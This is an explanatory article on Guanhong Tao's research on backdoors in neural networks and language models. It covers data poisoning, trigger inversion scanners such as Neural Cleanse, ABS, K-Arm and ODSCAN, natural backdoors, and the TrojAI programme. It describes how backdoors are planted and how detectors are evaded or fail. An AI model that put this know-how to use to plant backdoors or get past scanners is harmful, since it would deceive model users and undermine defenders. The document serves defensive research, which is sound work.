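# Guanhong Tao on detecting and inverting backdoors in neural networks and language models

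## Who Guanhong Tao is and what a backdoor is

Guanhong Tao is a computer security researcher at the University of Utah who studies how attackers can tamper with machine-learning systems and how defenders can detect it. Most of Tao's work concerns backdoors in neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts to fit examples. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a network shows only when its input contains a particular pattern. Nobody can find one by reading the weights as a programmer reads code, and Tao and collaborators have spent years working on other ways to tell whether a trained network has one.

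Guanhong Tao joined Purdue University's computer science department as a graduate student in autumn 2017, according to the department's page *Guanhong Tao*. Tao's adviser was Xiangyu Zhang, whose group also analyses ordinary software, and Purdue University's *Publications* lists papers on Android apps and compiled programs as well as neural networks. Two of the joint papers won awards. One, with Zhuo Zhang as lead author, describes a method for analysing compiled programs and won an ACM SIGPLAN Distinguished Paper Award in 2019. The other, led by Kaiyuan Zhang, describes a defence for federated learning, in which many participants train one model without pooling their data, and won a workshop's best paper award in 2022. Tao then became an assistant professor at the University of Utah, whose *Faculty* list has an entry for Tao dated 2 July 2024, under machine learning and computer security.

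Tao's software background shows in *Guanhong Tao*, a short statement that Tao wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Tao argues there that AI is entering critical systems and that engineers must validate and verify it, as they do conventional software, to prevent malicious manipulation and catastrophic consequences. The argument doesn't depend on a forecast about AI, and Tao gives no dates, probabilities or predictions of how capable it will become.

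### Trigger, target and poisoned data

A road-sign classifier is a network that receives a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. An attacker might want it to label stop signs as speed-limit signs, but only when the attacker chooses. One way to do this is data poisoning: the attacker pastes a small yellow sticker on some of the training photographs of stop signs, changes their labels to "speed limit" and returns them to the training set. Training fits the network to every example it receives, so the network learns to label ordinary stop signs correctly and stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target. If the attacker then puts the sticker on 200 new photographs of stop signs and the network labels 190 of them as speed limits, the attack success rate (ASR) is 95%.

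Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, recount that BadNets, the first work to put backdoors into image classifiers, used a simple visual trigger to make a network mislabel a stop sign, while the same network did well on ordinary test data. They cite a case in which altering 1% of the training data was enough, and others with high success at 0.005%, or one example in 20,000. An attacker doesn't always need the training data. Someone with access to the weights can change them directly, and someone who supplies the network's design can build the backdoor into its components.

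A good trigger rarely appears in ordinary use. If yellow stickers turned up on every tenth stop sign, the network would fail often enough for its owners to notice. But a trigger doesn't have to look artificial. On its *TrojAI* page, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gives the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker has trained it to treat anyone with a certain military patch as a civilian.

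### What a scanner has to work with

Backdoor scanning means deciding whether a trained model contains a backdoor. The defender usually got the model from somebody else. Reese and colleagues explain that organisations buy models from vendors, download them from public repositories or adapt existing ones to a new purpose, and then see little or nothing of the original training. IARPA adds that a backdoor could survive such adaptation. The defender has the model and a few clean samples, which are ordinary inputs without a trigger, but lacks the training data and doesn't know the trigger, the target or whether there is a backdoor at all.

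Ordinary testing won't reveal a backdoor, because it doesn't activate on clean samples. Guessing the trigger won't work either, because there are too many possibilities. A colour patch of five pixels by five, with 256 levels in each of three colour channels, has 256<sup>75</sup> versions, roughly a 1 followed by 180 zeros, and each could go in many places on the image. Reese and colleagues describe two other ways to look for a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. Trigger inversion, which most of the scanners Tao has worked on use, searches by optimization for a pattern that makes the model produce a given target output.

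Scanning is easy to confuse with input filtering and backdoor removal. Input filtering inspects each input as it arrives and leaves the model unchanged. It might stop an attack that uses a stickered stop sign, but it can't show whether a model has a backdoor before someone attacks it. Backdoor removal changes the model to try to make the trigger useless while keeping the model's accuracy. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a scanner may correctly flag a model that nobody knows how to repair.

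### Adversarial examples and model inversion

Backdoors also have a better-known cousin. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that an untampered network gets it wrong. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, a paper with Tao among its authors, give the standard definition. If C(x) is the class the network assigns to a correctly classified input x, then x′ is adversarial when

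C(x′) ≠ C(x) and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where Δ measures the distance between the two inputs and ε is the largest change the attacker may make. In the usual case the attacker computes a fresh alteration for each image and never touches the network. With an injected backdoor the attacker has changed the network in advance, and one sticker then works on photograph after photograph.

The distance Δ is normally a count or a sum over pixels, which only roughly approximates what people notice. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (2020), by Qiuling Xu, Tao and colleagues, drops the pixel limit and instead alters style, such as the colours of an object or its background. According to *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), one network turns the image into internal features, the attack shifts their mean and spread, and a decoder turns the result back into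 an image, with a penalty for losing the content. The altered picture can differ from the original at nearly every pixel and still show the same thing.

Tao has also studied model inversion, which reconstructs what a class looks like. In *MIRROR* (2022), An, Tao and colleagues attacked face-recognition models without any of the private training photographs. They took an image generator trained on public faces and searched its style settings until the recogniser identified the generated face as the chosen person. When they mixed such a face with pictures of people who closely resembled the target, 89.29% of the users in their study picked it out correctly. Model inversion threatens privacy and produces a likeness of the class, whereas a backdoor trigger may look nothing like the class it makes a model predict. For example, the trigger for a speed-limit sign may be a yellow sticker.

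### Two early detectors that look inside the network

Before focusing on scanning, Tao and colleagues built filters for adversarial examples. The fate of the first filter affects how to read every later detection rate. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) started from the hypothesis that a face-recognition network given an ordinary photograph relies on features people can name, such as eyes and nose. An adversarial photograph was supposed to work through neurons (the network's units of computation) that correspond to nothing a person would recognise. If so, one could detect adversarial photographs by amplifying the first group of neurons, damping the rest, and checking whether the network's answer changes.

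To find the neurons for the nose, say, they replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and noted which neurons changed by more than the median for their layer. Then they pasted the original nose onto other faces and noted which neurons stayed comparatively still. A neuron that passed both tests was a "witness" for the nose. Both directions mattered: with only one of the two tests, false alarms on honest photographs rose to between 20% and 31%. Ten photographs sufficed for the extraction, and each attribute had fewer than 20 witnesses in any layer. The team then made a second copy of the network, without retraining, in which each witness's value v became

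v′ = εv + (1 − e<sup>−(v − min)/(βσ)</sup>)v.

Here ε is a fixed boost of 1.15 (not the ε of the definition above), min is the lowest value, and σ measures the spread. β, which the paper sets to 60, controls how much extra the strongest neurons receive. An input counts as adversarial if the two copies disagree on it. Across seven kinds of attack on VGG-Face, a widely used face recogniser, the detector, called AmI, caught 94% of adversarial photographs and wrongly flagged 9.91% of normal ones. Feature squeezing, a rival method that coarsens the image and checks whether the answer changes, caught 55% and wrongly flagged 23.3%.

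Within months, Carlini's *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) showed that untargeted attacks could evade the detector every time, even when they were made without taking it into account. Carlini reports, from personal communication, that AmI's authors replied that they had intended a limit on the size of the alterations about a third of what nearly all earlier work allowed. Their paper doesn't state that limit, and Carlini's result holds within it.

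A later re-test suggests that detection also depends heavily on how β is set. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Qian Ma, not Tao's co-author Shiqing Ma), ran the published code with β at 60 and caught 19% of the examples from one patch attack, where the original paper reports 97%. With β at 8 they got exactly 97%. The formula multiplies the value of a neuron three spreads above the minimum by about 1.20 when β is 60 and 1.46 when it is 8. Other attacks needed values between 12 and 19 to match the published figures, and a defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't choose among them. Ma and Ye also found that a β of 5 caught three adversarial examples of Carlini's kind that had slipped through at 60, but by their own counts the detector then also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the original network still classified correctly,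 about 92%. They also report that results shifted with the operating system and software framework, though on a handful of images per setting.

Carlini advised researchers to find out why attacks fail before calling a defence effective. A detection rate against ready-made attacks is at best an upper limit on the rate against an attacker who knows the defence and works around it. The same applies to backdoor scanners, which researchers usually test on backdoors they plant themselves or take from earlier papers.

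NIC, which appeared in the same month as Carlini's note, did include a test of that kind. It borrows an idea from software security, where a running program can check that it reached each instruction by a permitted route and that its variables hold sensible values. Ma and colleagues applied similar checks to the layers of a network, covering the activation values in each layer and what they call provenance, meaning which active neurons in one layer lead to which in the next. Modelling provenance directly would take far too many dimensions, so they attached a small classifier to each layer and recorded which pairs of predictions neighbouring layers give on benign inputs. The classifier on an early layer might predict "bat" and the next one "bird", since both have wings, but "dog" followed by "bird" is suspicious. The filter learns only from benign inputs, so it needs no examples of attacks.

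Ma and colleagues tested NIC against 11 attacks on 13 models. They report detection rates above 90% in every case, with false alarm rates below 4% in most cases and below 15% on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs. One of the 11 was a backdoor attack, so NIC can also filter inputs that carry a trigger. When the attacker knew the method in full, NIC raised the average alteration needed by a factor of 1.4 and the time needed by a factor of 1,200. This makes an attack harder but still possible, and the measurement comes from MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, on which defences have often looked better than on harder data.

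### TrojAI

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) set up a programme called Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI), where scanners could be tested independently of any research group. IARPA announced the programme to prospective teams in February 2019 and started it in 2020. In 2022 it expanded the programme to cover more kinds of AI and the removal of backdoors. The final report is dated 23 January 2026.

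For each round of the programme, the testers, chiefly the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, prepared a collection of models, some clean and some with backdoors. Teams submitted software to judge whether a model contained a backdoor. The testers ran it on models they had withheld from the teams and posted the scores on a public leaderboard, which was also open to outside groups. Withholding the models makes it much harder to choose a convenient β after seeing the answers. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classification in 2021, object detection and malware detection in 2022, game-playing agents in 2023 and large language models in 2024. In some rounds in the final year, teams had to repair a model.

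Zhang's group at Purdue did very well at this. Guangyu Shen lists first place in 14 of 20 rounds in *Guangyu (Noah) Shen*. Shen completed a doctorate under Zhang, is now at Google DeepMind, and has lectured in Tao's course on machine learning security at Utah. The record belongs to the whole team, and Tao co-authored many of the scanners the group produced in those years, usually with Shen, Yingqi Liu or Siyuan Cheng in the lead. The final report lists Zhang, Shen and Cheng as its Purdue authors. The team won its 14 rounds with more than one scanner. Reese and colleagues found that a technique that worked on images often failed on language, and that each new domain required significant work from the teams. They judge trigger inversion to have been arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

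## Trigger inversion: reconstructing the pattern that flips a classifier

A small sticker is enough to make a backdoored road-sign classifier call every sign a speed limit, whereas with an untampered classifier someone would have to repaint a large part of each sign. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a scanner that uses this difference in size, and most later work on trigger inversion builds on it. Since the target could be any label, the scanner searches for the smallest pattern that sends all the clean samples to each label in turn. It then checks whether the pattern for one label is far smaller than the others.

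The pattern has two parts. One, p, holds a new colour for every pixel. The other, the mask m, holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the new colour to use. Stamping the pattern on an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p.

Where m is 0 the pixel stays as it was, and where m is 1 the new colour replaces it. For a candidate target t, the search looks for the m and p that minimize

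L(M(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁

across the clean samples. M is the model, and the loss L is low when the model answers t. ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, and λ sets the price of a larger mask. The search uses gradient descent: it calculates how a slight change to each number in m and p would affect the total, moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

This yields one mask size per label. Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index for each size by dividing its distance from the median by the typical spread. An unusually small mask with an index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. If the median mask size is 64, the spread is 13, and "speed limit" needs only 16, its index is (64 − 16)/13, or about 3.7. The scanner then flags the model and gives "speed limit" as the likely target. The defender also gets a picture of the suspected trigger, whereas weight analysis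 gives only a probability, as Reese and colleagues point out.

This method depends on several assumptions. The trigger has to be small, or its target label won't stand out. It has to work on nearly every input, because the search looks for a single pattern that flips all the samples. It also has to be a fixed pattern of pixels blended into the image, because that is the only form the formula can express. Most labels have to be free of backdoors, and the defender needs clean, correctly labeled samples.

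Some of these premises fail easily. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee, Tao and colleagues (2019) tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With one common network design, it caught every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image and none whose trigger covered more than 6%. At 6%, detection depended heavily on the number of clean samples, falling from around 67% with all 50,000 training images to 20% with one image per class. They add that an attacker has little reason to keep the trigger small, since nobody sees it until the attack.

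### Cutting the search

The search can also end on the wrong pattern. Liu and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle as the trigger for "airplane". Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of recovering something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of producing what looked like a wing. A wing is a legitimate reason to classify an image as an airplane, and the pattern is too large to suggest a backdoor.

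ABS, short for artificial brain stimulation, narrows the search by testing individual neurons inside the network. It feeds in a clean image, sets one neuron to a range of values, and records how the output changes. A neuron is suspect if it can raise the score of one label whatever the image shows. Some benign neurons do this too, such as one that responds to wings, so ABS then searches for an input pattern that activates the suspect neuron. It flags the model only if such a pattern consistently flips images to that label. On 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, ABS detected over 90% of the backdoors in most settings, using one clean image per label. This narrower search assumes that a single neuron is enough to set off the backdoor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced attacks may violate this assumption, and that testing groups of neurons would make the search vastly larger.

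K-Arm, which Shen and Tao published with colleagues in 2021, saves time by avoiding the full search that Neural Cleanse runs for every label, since nearly all of those searches are wasted. It treats the choice of label as a bandit problem, in which a gambler uses past payouts to decide which slot machine to play next. K-Arm spends a few optimization steps on one label, then chooses the next according to how small each trigger is and how fast it has been shrinking. Some randomness in the choice keeps the true target from dropping out early. In one TrojAI model that Reese and colleagues describe, the target's trigger was still larger than many others until the fifth round, but K-Arm found the backdoor because it also uses the rate of shrinking. They report that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse, with slightly better accuracy.

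### Replacing the mask

ABS and K-Arm change where to search for a trigger, but both still represent it as a mask and a pattern. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues argued that this representation is a reason searches get stuck.

The search is difficult because the formula multiplies m by p. Changing a pixel's colour p affects x′ in proportion to m, so where the mask is near 0 there is almost no information about which colour would help. Changing m affects x′ in proportion to p − x, so while the colour is wrong there is no gain from raising the mask. A pixel that belongs in the trigger can therefore stay out of it. The size penalty does not help, because it is the same for 100 pixels at a mask value of 0.1 as for ten pixels at 1. Neural Cleanse tends to spread faint changes over much of the image, and many of them are necessary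 for the trigger to work. In one CIFAR-10 example, where the goal was to have planes classified as dogs, its trigger changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels and had an ASR of 66%. When Tao and colleagues removed the faintest changes step by step, the ASR began to fall quickly at around 150 pixels. The new method's trigger changed 39 pixels and had an ASR of 83%.

Tao and colleagues drop the mask and give each pixel value two numbers, b₊ for brightening and b₋ for darkening:

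x′ = clip(x + 255·½(tanh(b₊) + 1) − 255·½(tanh(b₋) + 1)).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so each of the two terms runs from no change to the maximum change of 255. Clipping keeps the result within the valid range. Using two curves gives each a long flat stretch at zero change. A single tanh going from full darkening to full brightening would put "no change" at its steepest point, where the search can't easily settle. To brighten a pixel, the search increases b₊ and leaves b₋ on the flat part of its curve.

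The size penalty adds ½(tanh(b/10) + 1) for each b, which is 0.018 at b = −20 and 0.982 at b = 20. An unchanged pixel, with both numbers at −20, adds 0.036, and a pixel with one number at 20 and the other at −20 adds 1. Summed over the image, the total approximates the number of changed pixels, which the defender wants to minimize. For each b, only the largest of the three colour channels counts, so repainting a pixel completely adds no more than altering its red value. The search adjusts the weight of the penalty according to the current ASR.

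A faster version replaces the tanh curves in x′ with straight lines cut off at both ends. It works well for finding triggers in clean models, but finding planted triggers required the smooth curves. Tao and colleagues speculate that poisoning gives a model more complicated decision boundaries, with more places for the search to get stuck.

They first compared the triggers themselves on models with no planted backdoor, where some patterns can still act as triggers. On ImageNet, the new method made the classifier label loggerhead turtles as kangaroos by changing 822 pixels, with an ASR of 70% on photographs that the search had not used. Neural Cleanse changed about 27,000 pixels, over half the image, and reached 28%. When its trigger was cut down to 822 pixels, it reached 22%. Across eight pairs of classes, the new method had a mean ASR of 62.26%, compared with 42.25% for Neural Cleanse, and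 took under five minutes per trigger instead of about nine. The gain in ASR ranged from 12 to 46 percentage points for turtles but was only 8 to 10 for Persian cats, though the new method's triggers were again far smaller.

On CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues could test every pair of classes. Their triggers had a mean attack success rate of 78.22%. Neural Cleanse's triggers averaged 65.52%, which fell to 39.83% when the researchers trimmed them to the same size as their own. The new triggers were also more robust to small changes to the image. Most of Neural Cleanse's ImageNet triggers stopped working after a two-degree rotation.

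A better trigger helps a scanner only if it makes backdoored models easier to tell from clean ones, and the gains in detection were smaller. When Tao and colleagues added their search to K-Arm and ran it on 300 TrojAI models, accuracy rose by 2%, or about six models, from close to 90%. The improvement was more striking on WaNet, an attack whose trigger slightly warps the whole image, so the changed pixels differ from one photograph to the next. Neural Cleanse missed all four backdoored models that WaNet's creators had released, giving them anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, while the new method detected all four with indices between 2.25 and 3.15. Tao and colleagues found that the models had also learned simpler features during poisoning, such as curly lines, which a small pattern could imitate even though no fixed pattern of pixels can reproduce the warp itself.

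They acknowledge that the method still needs clean samples, and they don't know how to extend it to cases where the defender has none. A small trigger that survives rotation is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and they warn that attackers could use the method to find working triggers for models that other people have trained.

### When the form of the trigger is unknown

A defender can't count on every warping attack leaving curly lines behind. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, work from Rutgers University without Tao, made the form of the trigger part of the search. They assume that some transformation φ turns the image into a representation in which the trigger is a simple patch, and write

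x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·p).

If φ leaves its input unchanged, this reduces to the Neural Cleanse formula. Colour filters and warps need a different φ, so UNICORN trains two small networks to serve as φ and its inverse while it searches for m and p. This search could find many image changes unrelated to the backdoor, so it also requires that the altered image look like the original and that the trigger's effect inside the model produce the target label whatever else the image shows. Without the second requirement, mean ASR on one network fell from 94% to 65%.

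UNICORN's recovered triggers had a mean attack success rate of 95.60% across eight kinds of attack. On one CIFAR-10 network, the patterns from Neural Cleanse reached 92% when the real trigger was a patch, but 62% for WaNet and 56% for an attack that reduces the number of colour levels. K-Arm did about as badly on the last two, at 62.5% and 60%, while UNICORN exceeded 99% on all three. UNICORN can therefore recover a trigger from a model that has one, but these results are weaker evidence that it can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, because a more flexible search may also find more patterns that work on clean models.

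Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) modelled *BEAGLE* on the investigation of ordinary cyberattacks, where analysts study a captured attack and then write a scanner for others like it. BEAGLE starts with about ten images containing a trigger, taken from a model that someone has already attacked. It splits each image into a clean picture and a trigger, using an image generator to fill in what the clean picture probably looked like. It then groups similar triggers, records how their size, position and colours vary, and adds a term to the search that favours triggers of that kind. The resulting scanner can examine other models for which the defender has no captured images.

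To show why this might be needed, Cheng and colleagues tested existing scanners on five attacks, each with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models. Two attacks used patches, one that worked on every class and one that worked on a single class. Two used Instagram filters, and the last was WaNet. The table gives the share of models that each scanner judged correctly. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Scanner | Patch, every class | Patch, one class | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | WaNet |
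|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| ABS, set for patches | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| ABS, set for filters | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| BEAGLE | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

A scanner can fail even when it assumes the right general category of trigger. ABS with its filter setting handles the Nashville filter, which changes colours in a simple way, but not the Toaster filter. Reusing the captured triggers directly on new models also did poorly, with 0.58 on WaNet, because the same kind of attack takes a different form in each model. BEAGLE's advantage depends on somebody having noticed an attack and kept the images, so it can't help the first victim of a new kind of backdoor.

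The table also affects how to read competition results, because TrojAI teams had information that a buyer who downloads a model does not. Cheng and colleagues note that in the rounds up to then, teams learned the trigger types, size ranges and possible locations before each round. Teams usually wrote a separate search for each type and tried them one after another.

### Object detectors

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, while an object detector labels each object it recognizes and draws a box around it, as a self-driving car's vision system does with pedestrians and signs. A trigger can make the detector mislabel an object, miss one, report one that isn't there, or draw the box in the wrong place. A scanner therefore has to account for which object the attack affects, what happens to it, and where the trigger is. According to Reese and colleagues, scanners such as ABS and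 Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours to scan one detector, in a round that allowed ten minutes.

In 2024, *ODSCAN*, by Cheng, Shen and colleagues, again including Tao, cut this to about seven minutes. Part of the speedup comes from treating a moved box as two wrong labels, a problem that trigger inversion already handles. A typical detector proposes 8,732 boxes for every image and discards nearly all of them as background, leaving about eight. When a trigger seems to move a box, the detector has actually relabeled the original box as background and one of the discarded boxes as an object. ODSCAN also searches only near existing objects, since distant triggers rarely have a consistent effect, and it first rules out pairs of victim and target that look unlikely.

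An attacker can train an object detector to respond only to the exact trigger, so that an approximate reconstruction works on perhaps 50–70% of images. Some patches also work on more than 50% of images with clean detectors, so ODSCAN also checks how confident the detector is in the label it gives each affected box. In TrojAI's thirteenth round, ODSCAN scored 0.926 on ROC-AUC, the chance that a scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. The runner-up scored 0.763, and the best weight-analysis method scored 0.694.

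### Cost, transfer and weak backdoors

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion gave acceptable results in more than half of TrojAI's rounds. Purdue's entries had ROC-AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92 in the first four image-classification rounds, and 0.96 and 0.93 in the two object-detection rounds. Those are good scores, but at 0.9 a detector still ranks a clean model as more suspicious than a backdoored one in a tenth of comparisons. Trigger inversion also needs a lot of computing power and careful tuning, so it is hard to use on many models. It has trouble when several triggers share a target or when a trigger resembles ordinary data.

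ODSCAN shows that applying the same basic idea in a new domain can take a lot of new work. Detectors of all kinds were also fitted too closely to the round at hand. Reese and colleagues found that many were fairly robust to changes in network design or source data but extremely sensitive to the trigger's characteristics and to training details such as the learning rate, all of which an attacker chooses.

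An attacker who can show a model the trigger many times, or reach many of its users, may need the backdoor to work only occasionally. Reese and colleagues tested such backdoors in language models, using detectors built for backdoors with a high ASR. On question-answering models whose triggers mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, on a scale where the competition had required at least 0.75, the median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. The loss could be much larger on large language models. Four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.0 in the competition were tested on 12 models whose triggers all had an ASR below 95%, and in the worst case performance fell to roughly that of guessing. Twelve models are too few to say how often this would happen, and the experiment did not include image classifiers. But image scanners also rely on a high ASR. In their main comparisons, Tao and colleagues searched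 for a pattern that flips 90% of the clean samples, and a trigger that works on a third of them would not meet that threshold.

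## Natural backdoors, and the difficulty of removing any backdoor

Trigger inversion relies on the inference that if one small pattern sends nearly every input to the same label, somebody tampered with the model. But models that nobody tampered with can have such patterns too. Suppose that in a face recogniser's training photographs, one person always wears the same thick-rimmed glasses and nobody else wears a similar pair. The network may learn to recognise the glasses as much as the face, and a stranger who puts them on may pass for that person. The glasses would then be a natural backdoor, a pattern that works like a trigger although nobody planted it.

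*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Adding a patch of 25 by 25 pixels to the corner of hummingbird photographs made the classifier label 78% of them as juncos, another small bird. Enlarged, the patch resembles a junco's eyes and beak. Liu and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are inevitable, because any two classes differ in some features and one can copy those features from one class to the other. If a picture of a junco covered 80% of a hummingbird photograph, almost any classifier would label it a junco. This becomes a problem for a scanner when a much smaller patch has the same effect.

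That happened often in TrojAI's second round, which used synthetic traffic signs. In one clean model, two of the signs were blue octagons that differed only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS could turn one into the other by drawing something like the second symbol, which took no more pixels than a planted trigger, so both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as backdoored. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the round's 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. A stricter limit on trigger size doesn't help much, because the planted polygons ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. ABS could wrongly flag more than 400 of the 552 clean models if the limit were high enough to catch the largest polygons.

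False alarms matter even more outside a competition. About half of the models in that round had backdoors, but the share in a public repository is presumably far lower. If ten in 1,000 models had backdoors, a scanner that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged a tenth of the clean models would flag 108 models, 99 of them clean.

### What the trigger is made of

EX-RAY is an add-on that checks the triggers other scanners find. If a trigger consists of the same features that already separate the two classes, EX-RAY treats it as natural. A planted trigger, such as a purple polygon on a traffic sign, should involve features that have little to do with the difference between the signs.

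To make the comparison, EX-RAY takes clean images of both classes, say hummingbirds and juncos, and searches one of the network's later layers for the smallest set of neurons whose values it can swap to reverse the network's predictions. Copying the juncos' values into the hummingbirds must produce "junco", and vice versa. It then repeats the search with clean hummingbirds and hummingbirds carrying the trigger. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, EX-RAY dismisses the alarm.

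A simpler test would measure how closely the network's internal values for images with the trigger match those for real members of the target class, since a natural trigger should give a closer match. In the two models that Liu and colleagues use as examples, however, the distance was greater for the clean model (0.74) than for the backdoored one (0.59). Restricting the comparison to the neurons most important for each answer gave nearly equal distances of 0.21 and 0.22. Those neurons help the network recognise a class, but many of them may not help distinguish it from the other class.

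*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, published at a computer vision conference in 2022, presents EX-RAY. On thousands of models from TrojAI's second, third and fourth rounds, EX-RAY removed 78–100% of ABS's false positives. Overall accuracy rose by 17–41%, while missed backdoors increased by 0–30%. EX-RAY is likely to miss some backdoors because a planted trigger that resembles the target class will look natural. An attacker who knows the rule could try to design such a trigger.

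### Searching models nobody tampered with

For EX-RAY, natural backdoors are a source of error when detecting planted ones. Tao, Wang and colleagues studied them as a weakness in their own right in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022). They downloaded 56 normally trained models: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse compiled programs. They report 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. A 2024 version of the study by Tao, Cheng and colleagues, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, calls them "inherent" backdoors. It leaves out the two program-analysis models but still reports 315 backdoors.

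Their definition covers planted and natural backdoors alike. The model has to be accurate on ordinary inputs, and a single trigger has to send most inputs of the victim class to the target. A person looking at the altered input must also still see what was there before. An optimizer can't consult a person at every step, so Tao and colleagues replace this last condition with a limit on the size of the change. If f is the model, t the target and g(x) the input x with the trigger applied, they look for a g such that

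f(g(x)) = t for most x, and Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β.

Here h converts the image into the form to be measured, Φ is a distance, and β is the largest change allowed. The search adds a penalty that rises steeply as the change nears β.

The choice of h and Φ also gives them a way to classify backdoors. They sort 11 known attacks on image classifiers into four classes:

- **Class I** limits how many pixels change. It includes fixed patches, patches that move or vary from image to image, and composites that cover half the picture with another one.
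- **Class II** limits the total change across all pixels, as in WaNet's slight warping.
- **Class III** limits the largest change to any one pixel, as in faint overlays and reflections.
- **Class IV** limits the change in the image's features, as in Instagram filters and a "sunrise" style.

Attacks on text fall into three further classes, depending on whether they alter characters, words or sentence structure. One search can then cover a whole class.

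A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a standard image classifier from the official site of the software framework PyTorch assign the same label to 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Tao and colleagues compare it with a planted patch that covers 4.6%. Adding the single word "tomatoes" made a classifier of film reviews get 90% of the test reviews wrong.

Tao and colleagues set β by the size of the corresponding planted attack, so a natural composite backdoor could also replace half the image. Such backdoors had a mean ASR of 99.95% on 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, which the researchers call unsurprising. A person shown a car half covered by an airplane would probably not simply answer "car". The total of 315 therefore probably includes both serious weaknesses and cases where the classifier's answer is defensible.

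WaNet was the exception, with its natural counterpart averaging only 31.50%. Tao and colleagues conclude that no natural backdoor of this type exists, because such twisted lines don't occur in real photographs. If so, a warp that works on nearly every image would be better evidence of tampering than an equally effective patch.

They also ran older scanners on the downloaded models. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors, ABS found 53, and the team's 2022 optimizer found 65, all of them patches. As with UNICORN, a better search can also produce more false alarms.

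### Where they come from

Tao and colleagues think the training data is the main cause of natural backdoors. They built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 classifiers and tested them on classifiers with different designs. Most still had an attack success rate above 70%, compared with about 10% for guessing. They also trained three models on different random selections of 80% of the data. A trigger made for one of these models worked on the others 81–96% of the time, and all the triggers were mostly blue.

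This second test is weaker than it looks, because two random selections of that size share most of their images. Results across network designs were also mixed. Triggers found on ResNet-50, a conventional image network, rarely worked on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. But one trigger found on the transformer had an ASR of 80.40% there and 72.40% on ResNet-50. That trigger showed features of the target class, whereas the ResNet-50 trigger looked like random pixels. Triggers that show class features plausibly come from the data, as with the junco's beak, but random-looking ones seem to depend more on the network. Training settings mattered less. Smaller training batches lowered the ASR by around 20%, but the triggers still worked about half the time or more.

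In *Securing Code Understanding*, a later study by another group, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found similar results. They tested six language models for code on tasks such as finding defects and repairing programs, and found that natural backdoors were common. Dataset bias was one cause. For example, a model may come to associate a variable name with a label because the two often occur together in its training data. The training procedure had little effect. Natural backdoors were less effective than planted ones, but inputs that contained their triggers were harder to tell from clean inputs by the model's internal values.

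### TrojAI's test

Reese and colleagues also report weaker natural backdoors, which they prefer to call "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent. They first looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors got wrong. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these made up 4–14% of the clean models. In the second round, only two of the 72 clean test models met this criterion, whereas Liu and colleagues had estimated that up to 40% had natural backdoors. The two figures measure different things, since a natural backdoor need not fool most of the teams' detectors, and some of the best detectors may have filtered out natural triggers.

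The models that fooled most teams often had stronger adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples to make it more resistant to them. In the fifth round, half of these models came from just one of the 11 datasets, a set of Amazon grocery reviews. Neither pattern held in every round, and Reese and colleagues don't claim to have found a cause.

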